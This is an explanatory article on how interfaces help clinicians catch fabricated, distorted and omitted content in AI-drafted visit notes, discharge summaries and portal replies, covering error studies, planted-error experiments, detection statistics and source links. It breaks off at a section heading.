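# Interface Designs for Verifying AI Drafts in Electronic Health Records

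## AI drafts in the patient record and the errors they contain

An electronic health record is the software a hospital or practice uses to store a patient's visit notes, test results, medication lists, discharge letters, and messages sent through a web portal. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first versions of many of these texts. An AI draft is a first version that a clinician has not yet reviewed. The clinician is supposed to read and correct the draft, then sign it into the record or send it to the patient. Other clinicians will then rely on it.

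Designers have tried several ways to help clinicians review AI drafts. An interface can link each statement to its source, mark doubtful passages, list what the draft left out, block the signature until the clinician has responded to a changed medication, or show the draft in stages. The usefulness of each approach depends on the kind of error in the draft and on what the reviewer already knows.

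### Three kinds of draft

A visit note records one consultation. An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation and drafts the note from it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology, describes the steps. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript with the speakers labelled. A language model then writes the note from the transcript, and in some products it also has access to the patient's existing chart. Finally, the clinician reviews and approves the note. The source record, meaning the material the model drafted from, is therefore mainly the recording and its transcript.

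A transcript can differ from what was said in the recording. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test on narrated orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. They also report that speech recognition often omits or mistranscribes short sounds such as "mm-hm", which may be the patient's yes or no. A clinician who checks the note only against the transcript will not see such an error, and the recording may no longer exist because some products do not keep it.

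The clinician who reviews a visit note also conducted the visit. She knows what she examined and decided, so she can often recognise a false statement without consulting another source.

A chart summary condenses notes that other people wrote, sometimes over years. A hospital summary, or discharge summary, does the same for one admission and goes to the clinicians who take over the patient's care. The source record for both is the part of the chart that the software passes to the model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool from Epic, a vendor of health record software, at a Dutch academic hospital. The model received demographic data, the problem list, coded events and selected types of note in date order. It received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if someone had written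 them into a note. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) studied an older Epic tool at UC San Diego. That tool was limited to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, and one physician complained that the summary covered just two notes.

An emergency physician who has never met the patient may turn to a chart summary because she has not read the chart. A doctor who signs a discharge summary usually knows only part of the stay firsthand. She may have cared for the patient during the last two days and know about the first week only from colleagues' notes.

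An AI-drafted reply to a patient's portal message is based on the message and whatever parts of the chart the software adds. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. The person who answers the inbox reviews the draft and can see the patient's question, but may not know the patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary-care study in which physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest. The reply then goes to the patient, who is badly placed to notice a wrong instruction.

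### Kinds of error

Published studies often use "hallucination" for both invented and altered statements. Distinguishing the two is useful because reviewers find them in different ways.

A fabrication is a statement with no basis in the source record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* gives the example of a summary that included a follow-up appointment in rheumatology and neurology, neither of which was in the original note.

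A distortion has a basis in the source record but changes its meaning. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, one physician noticed that a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate when a cardiology note had assessed it as severe. Compression can also cause distortions. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a paper on hospital documentation, warns of lost qualifiers, since dropping a single word such as "possible" or "acute" changes the claim.

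An omission is clinically relevant information in the source record that the draft leaves out. Another of the San Diego summaries, for example, did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes listed it. Every summary leaves things out, so deciding whether something counts as an omission requires judgement that identifying a wrong dose does not.

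Some errors fit more than one category. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. The medication had been increased, but the reason was made up. According to the record, the patient had tolerated the lower dose and had not yet had the repeat blood test.

A fourth kind of error is the copied chart error, in which the draft faithfully repeats a mistake already in the chart. Counts of these errors are scarce, partly because an audit that only compares a draft with its source scores them as correct. The nearest evidence is *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a 290-bed hospital in Japan. Of the 19 hallucinations found there, 12 consisted of outdated information, such as an interim assessment value, that the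 draft presented as current. Strictly, these are distortions, because the old value was presumably right when it was recorded. But they show how easily a chart entry that looks true can mislead a reviewer who checks only that it exists.

### How common the errors are

The most detailed error count for deployed products dates from August 2026. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial ambient scribes. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product supplied two versions of each note, and the total came to 565.

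An AI model checked every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one known type of failure, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors, then filtered them by importance to 5,898. Two models from different developers, one of them the model that had proposed the candidates, then checked each note against its transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, spread across 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Because several passes could find the same error, these findings represent an estimated 265 distinct errors.

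None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many deployments would supply the patient's name and sex. Not counting invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergy and medication information. In one note, a dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day became 500 mg four times a day. In another, nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, replaced the patient's ibuprofen. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording, but the note lists a definite aspirin allergy, which could keep aspirin from somebody with a heart attack. Two of the products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, which accounted for 42 findings from ten consultations.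 During one of these calls, the clinician says that an examination would normally follow but is impossible, yet the note describes the rash in a physical-examination section.

Clinicians checked only a small part of the findings. One author, a physician, judged 21 surviving findings without knowing their status and upheld 20; an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also upheld all 13 rejected candidates mixed in among them. Either the models were stricter than clinicians would be, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error; the samples are too small to tell. The authors build commercial evaluation tools at the company Composo, so they have an interest in the finding that scribes need evaluating. They used no commercial product of their own in the measurement, took no external funding, and have published their prompts and all 618 findings.

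*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts in a short survey, half of them within about four hours of the visit. The survey asked about content from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person, content that nobody had discussed, missing information that the physician would have included, and bias. Physicians also rated the potential harm of each error, if left uncorrected, from 0 to 5.

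Omissions appeared in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, wrong or misattributed content in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5, the levels for serious risk. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

These figures are probably too low, because they exclude errors that the physicians missed while rating. The volunteers were also early adopters, and most of them rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes from the pilot. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes unedited, but the data don't show whether those 143 notes were correct.

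### Why the rates differ

In Taylor's pilot, 114 of the 356 drafts (about 32%) fell short of a perfect quality score. The similarity to the census rate is largely a coincidence. Fox and colleagues tested how much their own rate depended on the standard of review. For 115 of the notes, they gave one of their models the same candidate errors again, with instructions to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model accepted 79.0% of the candidates under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the original strict one, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. There is no ground truth for choosing between the two standards, so "one note in three" is best read as the strict end of a wide range.

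Error rates also depend on the unit of counting. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Pimenta and six co-authors, all affiliated with the vendor Tortus AI, counted hallucinations by sentence. According to Fox and colleagues, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This is far lower than the census figure, but it is a rate per sentence, not per note. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰).

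Omissions are the hardest type of error to compare across studies. They made up 54% to 86% of all errors in human audits of AI-written notes, but 23.1% in the census. The models in the census often rejected a proposed omission because it was immaterial or because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The shares of notes with at least one omission are much closer, at 15.4% in the census and 18% in the Davis pilot.

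The main difficulty with the evidence on hospital summaries is that raters could not always check them against the chart. In a study by Mehri and colleagues, eight clinicians compared 292 AI summaries with physicians' versions, without knowing which was which, and reported no hallucinations. But they did not have the chart, and without it they could not tell a wrong dose from a right one, so the lack of reported hallucinations is weak evidence about fabrications and distortions. Their completeness ratings are more informative, since even without the chart they scored 20 of the AI summaries (6.8%) low. In San Diego, physicians' comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and only 5 about hallucinated or erroneous content, but these counts cover only what physicians chose to write down, and the model dated from March 2023.

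The clinician-written notes that AI drafts replace also contain errors. The census has no such notes for comparison, but in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### What the reviewer brings to the draft

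All of these rates describe drafts before review, and much depends on that review. Fox and colleagues point out that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device if a clinician checks the summary. Measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires separate experiments, but there is a general reason to expect that they miss some.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the plausible but untested concern that fluent, confident text makes the bias worse.

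The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The size of the effect may not carry over to proofreading notes, because rating a mammogram is a different task and 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong.

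### A running example

The following case is invented. A 74-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, goes home after nine days in hospital. A language model drafts the discharge summary from her chart. The doctor who must sign it has looked after her for the last two days. The draft reads:

> 74-year-old woman with known atrial fibrillation, admitted with worsening heart failure. Breathlessness and ankle swelling improved on intravenous furosemide. Lungs clear on auscultation at discharge. Medication: metoprolol 50 mg once daily, furosemide 40 mg once daily. Allergies: penicillin. Heart failure clinic in two weeks.

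It contains four faults.

| Fault | AI draft | Chart | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Metoprolol 50 mg | Metoprolol 25 mg | Distortion |
| B | Lungs clear on auscultation | No record of a lung examination | Fabrication |
| C | No mention of apixaban | Ward team stopped apixaban, a blood thinner, after a bleed | Omission |
| D | Penicillin allergy | Allergy list has penicillin; a later test disproved the allergy | Copied chart error |

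Metoprolol slows the heart, and twice the intended dose could leave the patient faint or worsen her heart failure. A doctor who set the dose herself may catch fault A. Fault B reads like a routine sentence, and if it stays in the summary, the next clinician to hear crackles in the patient's lungs may mistake them for a new finding.

Fault C is probably the most dangerous. Patients with atrial fibrillation commonly take a blood thinner, so a family doctor who sees none on the list may well restart apixaban. The patient may also still have a box of it at home. The hospital doctor was not on the ward when the bleed happened, and nothing in the draft would prompt her to ask about it.

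Fault D would needlessly keep the patient from a whole class of antibiotics. If the doctor checks it, she will most likely open the allergy list, which contains the same error. The test result that disproves the allergy is in a clinic letter from two years earlier.

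## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The doctor in the running example might review her draft on a new screen that links each sentence to the chart. She might find it easy to use, open several links, shorten the opening and turn the medication line into a list. She might then sign without correcting the metoprolol dose, which is twice what it should be, or adding the missing apixaban. A study that recorded her satisfaction, her clicks and the amount of text she changed would count this session as a success.

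Published studies use some outcomes that measure errors more directly than others. The table starts with those that reveal least about errors and ends with the one that matters most to patients.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it reveals about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Ratings of ease, usefulness or workload | Nothing directly; clinicians may use a design they like |
| Stated trust | Ratings of how accurate or safe drafts seem | What clinicians believe about errors |
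| Clicks on sources | How often reviewers open a source | Whether reviewers had a chance to compare |
| Amount of editing | Share of the text that reviewers change | That the text changed, for whatever reason |
| Detection rate | Share of the errors present that reviewers find and correct | Whether reviewers catch errors |
| Errors left in signed text | Errors in the final version, including any the reviewer added | What the next reader receives |
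| Harm | Injuries or wrong treatment that follow | Whether the errors hurt anyone |

Researchers can easily collect the first four measures because they don't need to know what was wrong with the draft. For the same reason, they can't use these measures to show that anyone caught an error. If a reviewer changes nothing, either the draft was sound or she missed the errors, and researchers need a list of the draft's errors to tell which.

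In one live pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients, covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. The lower scores are a benefit, but they don't show whether the replies were correct. In another pilot, better prompts reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings. Clinicians can only give a thumbs down to an error they notice, so these ratings leave out the errors they miss, which are of most concern.

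Clicks are a slightly more direct measure, since a reviewer who never opens the source cannot compare it with the draft. But a reviewer may open a source without reading it, and reading it may not help. If the doctor checks the penicillin allergy (fault D) against the allergy list, she will find the same mistake there and trust the draft more than before.

The detection rate can fall even when fewer errors remain in the signed text. Suppose one model makes ten errors and reviewers catch eight, while a better model makes two and reviewers catch one. The detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, but the signed text contains one error instead of two. A hospital choosing between whole systems should therefore count the errors that remain. The detection rate is a more direct measure for comparing two screens that show the same drafts.

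Harm is the hardest outcome to measure because many errors never affect treatment, and when one does, the injury may appear months later in another clinic. Researchers usually rate potential harm instead, as the physicians in the Davis pilot did. These ratings at least give more weight to a missed blood thinner than to a misspelt street name.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Of the weaker measures, the amount of editing is the most tempting. The software records it automatically, and heavy editing looks like careful review.

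In one study of AI-drafted notes, clinicians' edits involved clinical content more often than a switch between lay and medical wording. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine, in which 73 clinicians had edited an ambient scribe's draft. Eight coders sorted 713 edited passages by content, and a passage could fall into several categories. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes between lay and medical wording appeared in 7.2%.

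Besides making substantive edits, clinicians rearranged the drafts a good deal. They turned paragraphs into lists, moved social history to its own section and cut duplicated text. Guo and colleagues describe this as one of five recurring kinds of edit, but their coding scheme had no category for layout, so they cannot say how common it was. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that both lay and clinical terms became sparser between draft and final note, and concluded that clinicians act mainly as "compressors and organizers" of the text.

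Even an edit to clinical content may not correct an error. In one example from the coding scheme, a clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". The draft may have left out a detail that the patient mentioned, or the clinician may have remembered something that wasn't in the recording. Guo and colleagues had no access to the recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

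Clinicians often add things that the model could not have known. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to the assessment and plan in 30,000 encounters drafted by a product of Abridge, the company where most of them work or were interns. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support, such as a detail from an unrecorded conversation. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the 57% of notes that a language model flagged by the 80% that one researcher upheld when checking 20 encounters by hand. Still, many edits seem to add new information, and such an edit is not evidence that the clinician checked the rest of the draft.

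Clinicians edit drafts for other reasons too. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians under closer billing and legal scrutiny put more effort into correcting errors, restoring details and rewriting text to fit the norms of their specialty. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to Indian practice. When they instructed the model to make edits instead of changing the text themselves, they saved effort but introduced errors.

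Conversely, a vital correction can be tiny. The doctor fixes fault A by changing "50" to "25", which alters less than 1% of the summary's characters, so a measure of editing volume would barely register the correction.

### What physicians miss without any aid

To learn whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. In a planted-error study, they give reviewers drafts with known errors and count how many the reviewers correct. The main example for AI drafts is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, April 2025).

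In the experiment, 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. They edited the replies and sent them in a simulation. Four of the drafts were faulty, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults. One draft had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

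Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each of the four faulty drafts, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, a physician missed two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 failed to repair each draft, four to eight must have edited it without fixing the fault. This is the most direct evidence that editing a draft is not the same as catching its errors.

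Physicians missed omissions about as often as factual errors. Five physicians dealt with the missed ketoacidosis. No faulty draft had a lower count, but none was more than two physicians higher, and with 20 participants that difference could easily be chance. The review by O'Kane and colleagues suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer must notice what is absent. Biro's experiment hardly tests this idea, because the child's symptoms were in the message on the screen and a physician could notice the problem by reading it carefully. Nothing on the discharge summary's screen mentions apixaban (fault C), and reviewers probably miss that kind of omission more often.

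The physicians' opinions of the drafts were much better than their performance at catching errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 95% found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. The questionnaire alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about safety.

Two limits matter for any later comparison. The experiment used only four faults, so a different four might have produced quite different rates. It also had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without AI drafts. Some might have overlooked the ketoacidosis while writing from scratch, so the experiment shows how often physicians miss faults in AI drafts, but not whether the drafts caused the misses.

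Human review can be much more effective than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech-recognition notes in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly.

### Hospital summaries after editing

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied text that had already been reviewed. They took 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone hospitals in New York, each lasting four to eight days. They had two accounts of each stay, one written by the patient's own physicians and one generated by a tool built into Epic's health record software.

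The tool used models from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the individual notes, and GPT-4 merged these into daily summaries and then into lists of what had changed since the day before. Such summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read far more text at once and no longer need to summarise in stages, so these drafts are a poor guide to the quality of current products.

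Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited the accounts without being told who had written them. They had 10 minutes to read each patient's chart and then 3 minutes to improve each account. The goal was to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or erroneous entries). Eight attending physicians (senior doctors who supervise residents) then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

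The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues infer that the AI drafts were closer to the quality standard before editing. This is plausible as far as completeness is concerned, because the residents added nearly twice as many characters to the physicians' text as to the AI text, and the attending physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete.

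The accuracy results favored the physician accounts instead. Attending physicians judged the edited physician account to have fewer confabulations in 26.0% of comparisons and the edited AI account to have fewer in 9.5%, and they saw no difference in the remaining 64.5%. The AI text, which residents edited less, therefore ended up with somewhat more errors. A hospital that measured quality by editing volume would have missed this.

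In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician account, the attending physicians rated it only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI confabulations to awkward wording or the order of events, and they did not assess potential harm. Exact agreement between the two raters of a pair was low, at 26% to 47% depending on the quality being rated.

Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. The result fits that explanation, but the attending physicians rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many confabulations each draft contained before editing. The residents may have missed a larger share of the errors in AI text, or they may have caught the same share and left more behind because the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the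 three-minute limit may also have left more errors uncorrected than ordinary work would. At least one of them works for Epic, which made the tool.

### Telling better detection from more editing

A detection rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer could catch every error by changing every statement. Researchers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, which measures how often reviewers correct text that was already correct. Rewording a correct sentence without changing its meaning should not count as a false alarm.

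Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, separates two things that a design might change. One is the ability to tell faulty text from sound text. The other is readiness to edit, meaning how little doubt it takes before the reviewer makes a change. The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") measures the ability:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who corrects faulty and sound text equally often has a d′ of zero.

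Suppose that reviewers without an aid correct one third of the errors and needlessly change 5% of the accurate statements. With an aid, they correct half of the errors but needlessly change 10% of the accurate statements.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 33% | 5% | −0.43 + 1.64 = 1.21 |
| With the aid | 50% | 10% | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 |

The hit rate rises by 17 percentage points, but d′ barely changes because the false-alarm rate also rises, from 5% to 10%. If the aid had only made reviewers more willing to edit, d′ would have stayed at 1.21, and the hit rate at 10% false alarms would have been about 47%. So about 14 of the 17 points come from reviewers being more willing to edit, and fewer than three come from their being better at telling errors from correct text. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 5%, the same rise in hits would have raised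 d′ to 1.64.

Greater readiness to edit can be useful. A few needless changes may be acceptable when a missed error could restart a blood thinner after a bleed. But a hospital might get the same effect without buying a new interface, by telling its doctors to be more suspicious. Needless changes also take time, and some of them turn correct statements into wrong ones.

A paper that reports d′ should state the choices behind the calculation. Omissions leave no faulty sentence to correct, so a fact in the chart that the draft rightly left out counts as a sound statement, and adding it counts as a false alarm. The simple formula also assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows normal distributions with equal variance for faulty and sound text. If a reviewer makes no false alarms, the z-score of the false-alarm rate is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the counts or pool reviewers. Biro's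 detection figures are not enough to calculate d′, because it also depends on how often the physicians made needless corrections to the 14 sound drafts.

### How large a trial needs to be

Biro's physicians repaired about a third of the faulty drafts. A designer might reasonably hope to raise that to a half. Take a trial with two arms, one with the aid and one without, that should have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

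n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 1/3, p₂ is 1/2 and p̄ is their average, 5/12. This gives about 137 error opportunities per arm, where an opportunity is one reader encountering one error.

This would be enough if every opportunity were independent, but a careful reader tends to do well on all her drafts and a hurried one badly. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one reader's results are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete resemblance). With four errors per reader and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the required number of opportunities grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 178 per arm. That takes 45 readers per arm, or 90 in total. If the correlation were 0.3, each arm would need 66 readers.

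An experiment with 20 physicians can show that misses are common, but it is too small to compare two designs. With ten physicians per design, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an increase from a third to a half in the share of errors caught. If a small trial finds "no significant difference" between two screens, that is weak evidence that they work equally well.

A trial needs even more readers to measure false alarms. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need about 72 readers per arm, assuming 14 sound drafts per reader and the same correlation of 0.1. With 45 per arm, it would have only about a 60% chance of detecting that rise. A trial designed only to measure whether reviewers catch more errors is therefore more likely to show an aid's benefit than a rise in false alarms.

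Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each reader work both with and without the aid, since differences between readers then largely cancel out. But someone who finds a planted error in the first half may search harder in the second. Researchers can balance the order of the two conditions, but readers will still remember what they found.

These calculations do not account for which errors a study uses. If ninety readers all see the same four errors, the study gives a precise estimate for those four only. To claim that an aid helps reviewers catch wrong doses in general, a study must test it on many different wrong doses.

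### Planted errors and vigilance

Researchers can enlarge a trial at lower cost by planting more errors per reader. With eight errors per reader instead of four, 30 readers per arm would be enough. But if each reader still reviewed 18 drafts with at most one error in each, almost half of the drafts would contain an error, and readers would soon learn to expect them.

Reviewers' vigilance depends on how often they expect to find errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts in their experiment may have made the physicians less vigilant, because people grow complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If so, reviewers should do worse in practice wherever errors are rarer than in the experiment. Four of the experiment's 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. That is below the share of scribe notes with any verified failure in the census, but most of the planted faults were serious, and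 only 5.3% of drafts in the Davis pilot contained a serious error. If the pilot's rate is typical, Biro's physicians met serious faults up to four times as often as they would at work, and they still missed most of them.

Knowing that researchers will inspect their edits may also make reviewers read more carefully than they would at the end of a clinic. But a simulated patient cannot come to harm, so reviewers may put less effort into an invented message than into one from a patient they know. They also have no memories of the patient that might help them spot a false statement. No study of AI drafts has measured the net effect of these influences.

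Artificial study conditions distort a comparison between two arms less than they distort either arm's detection rate, because both groups work under the same conditions. The comparison can still mislead when an aid depends on the reader's attention. A link that the reader has to open, for example, may work well for alert volunteers and poorly for tired clinicians who have seen 50 sound drafts in a row.

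As precautions, researchers can tell participants that the study concerns drafting in general, reveal the planted errors afterwards, and allow a realistic amount of time. They can also separately analyse the first planted error each reader meets, because a reader who has not yet caught one has less reason to be on guard.

The most realistic design would plant serious errors no more often than they occur in practice. At the Davis rate of 5.3%, a reader would have to review about 75 drafts to encounter four serious errors. A trial with 90 readers would therefore require about 6,750 reviews, compared with 360 in Biro's experiment.

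## Linking each statement to the chart or the recording

A source link takes the reader from a statement in the draft to the passage or moment of audio that is supposed to support it. The doctor in the running example could click on "metoprolol 50 mg" and go straight to the medication chart, which gives 25 mg. Without the link, she would have to open the chart, find the right list and look for the drug, and she may not bother when she has nine days of notes and a full ward.

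A clinician who follows a link from a statement to its source still has to compare the two texts. The source passage supports the statement only if, read in context, it establishes what the statement says. A linked passage may concern the same drug, symptom or day without doing so.

### Building the link

Software can create links while the model writes, or match the finished text to the source afterwards.

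*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford workflow that links statements to their source notes as the summary is written. A model drafts a hospital summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the other progress notes in date order. For each note, the model is prompted to pick out important information, add it to the summary and attach a tag such as "PROG NOTE 7" to every new statement. At the end, the model checks for unsupported claims, and the software links each tag to the full note.

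The tag identifies the note that the model was processing when it added the statement, so it should usually point to the right document. But the model generates the tag the same way it generates the rest of the text, so it can write the wrong tag or omit it. Each round also revises the summary, so a later round may add a fact from a different note to a sentence that is already tagged.

Some systems gather the evidence before they write. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues had a model extract predefined items about heart failure from selected notes, along with their dates. A second step turned these extracts into a readable summary with references. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe a similar process in a Duke University tool that answers clinicians'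 questions about a patient's record. Scout searches the notes and test results, collects the relevant passages and then writes an answer with citations.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) added the links after generating the summary. GPT-4 summarised a medical note in plain language, split the summary into small claims and then matched the claims to passages in the note. The researchers point out that such links do not necessarily reflect how the model produced the summary. The links can still help a reviewer, because a passage that establishes a statement does so whether or not the model used it. The greater risk is that, if the matching step always returns the closest passage, it will link fabricated statements to passages too.

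### What the link opens

The simplest link leads to a whole document. The *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, from the Stanford workflow, has a "Show Citations" control, and each citation contains the date and text of a progress note. An eleven-sentence account of the hospital stay has one citation, at the end. Some statements, including one reporting a negative stool test for a stomach bacterium, have no citation of their own. To check one of the eleven sentences, a reader has to search the whole cited note, and the fact may be in a different note.

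Verma and colleagues put their references at the foot of the summary, with the type and date of each note. Physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling down to them, and asked for them to appear when hovering over the text. Some also wanted to see who had written the source, which could help them judge its reliability.

A link to a sentence or phrase saves the reader from searching the source for the relevant passage. The interface by Kambhamettu and colleagues shows the summary and the note side by side, and hovering over a claim highlights the matching passage. Scout has an "evidence card", a panel that shows the original note or data point next to the citation (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026).

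A single sentence can be misleading out of context. Grolleau and colleagues found a summary that presented apixaban as a new treatment, when the patient had switched to it from fondaparinux, another blood thinner. A link to a sentence recording the start of apixaban would have seemed to support the summary. The reader would have needed an earlier note to see that the patient was already taking a blood thinner and to ask why the treatment changed. Highlighting the sentence inside the full note at least lets the reader see the surrounding text.

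### Citation precision and recall

Two ratios describe how well links support a draft:

Citation precision = links whose source supports the statement ÷ all links

Citation recall = statements that their links fully support ÷ all statements that need support

Apart from the patient's age and sex, the invented discharge summary contains eight statements: the atrial fibrillation, the reason for admission, the improvement on furosemide, the clear lungs, the two doses, the allergy and the follow-up appointment. Suppose the software links seven of them and finds nothing for the lungs. Six of the links lead to supporting passages, but the metoprolol link leads to the entry for 25 mg, which does not support the stated dose of 50 mg.

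Precision is then 6/7, or 86%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%. If the software had linked the statement about clear lungs to an irrelevant passage, recall would have stayed at 75% and precision would have fallen to 75%.

The penicillin link counts as a success in both ratios because the allergy list contains penicillin. The missing apixaban affects neither ratio. If the doctor corrected the metoprolol dose and deleted the sentence about the lungs, the summary would have perfect precision and recall, even though the penicillin and apixaban faults would remain.

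Kambhamettu and colleagues asked clinical informatics fellows to check 159 links from ten medical notes. The fellows judged 129 completely correct, a precision of 81%. Another 18 had small differences in meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" linked to rhinopharyngitis, an inflammation of the nose and throat that does not always cause both symptoms. Counting these as correct would raise precision to 92%. The remaining 12 were wrong, including some that led to only one of two relevant sentences. Measuring recall would require counting all the claims that needed support, including any without a link.

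Most of the wrong links arose because the summary contained a hallucination, so precision measures the quality of the draft as well as the linking. It can even penalise the link that a reviewer needs most. The metoprolol link, for example, counts as a failure because it leads to the correct dose, which contradicts the draft. A better test for review software would be whether the link leads to the passage that confirms or refutes the statement.

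### "Click to inspect" step by step

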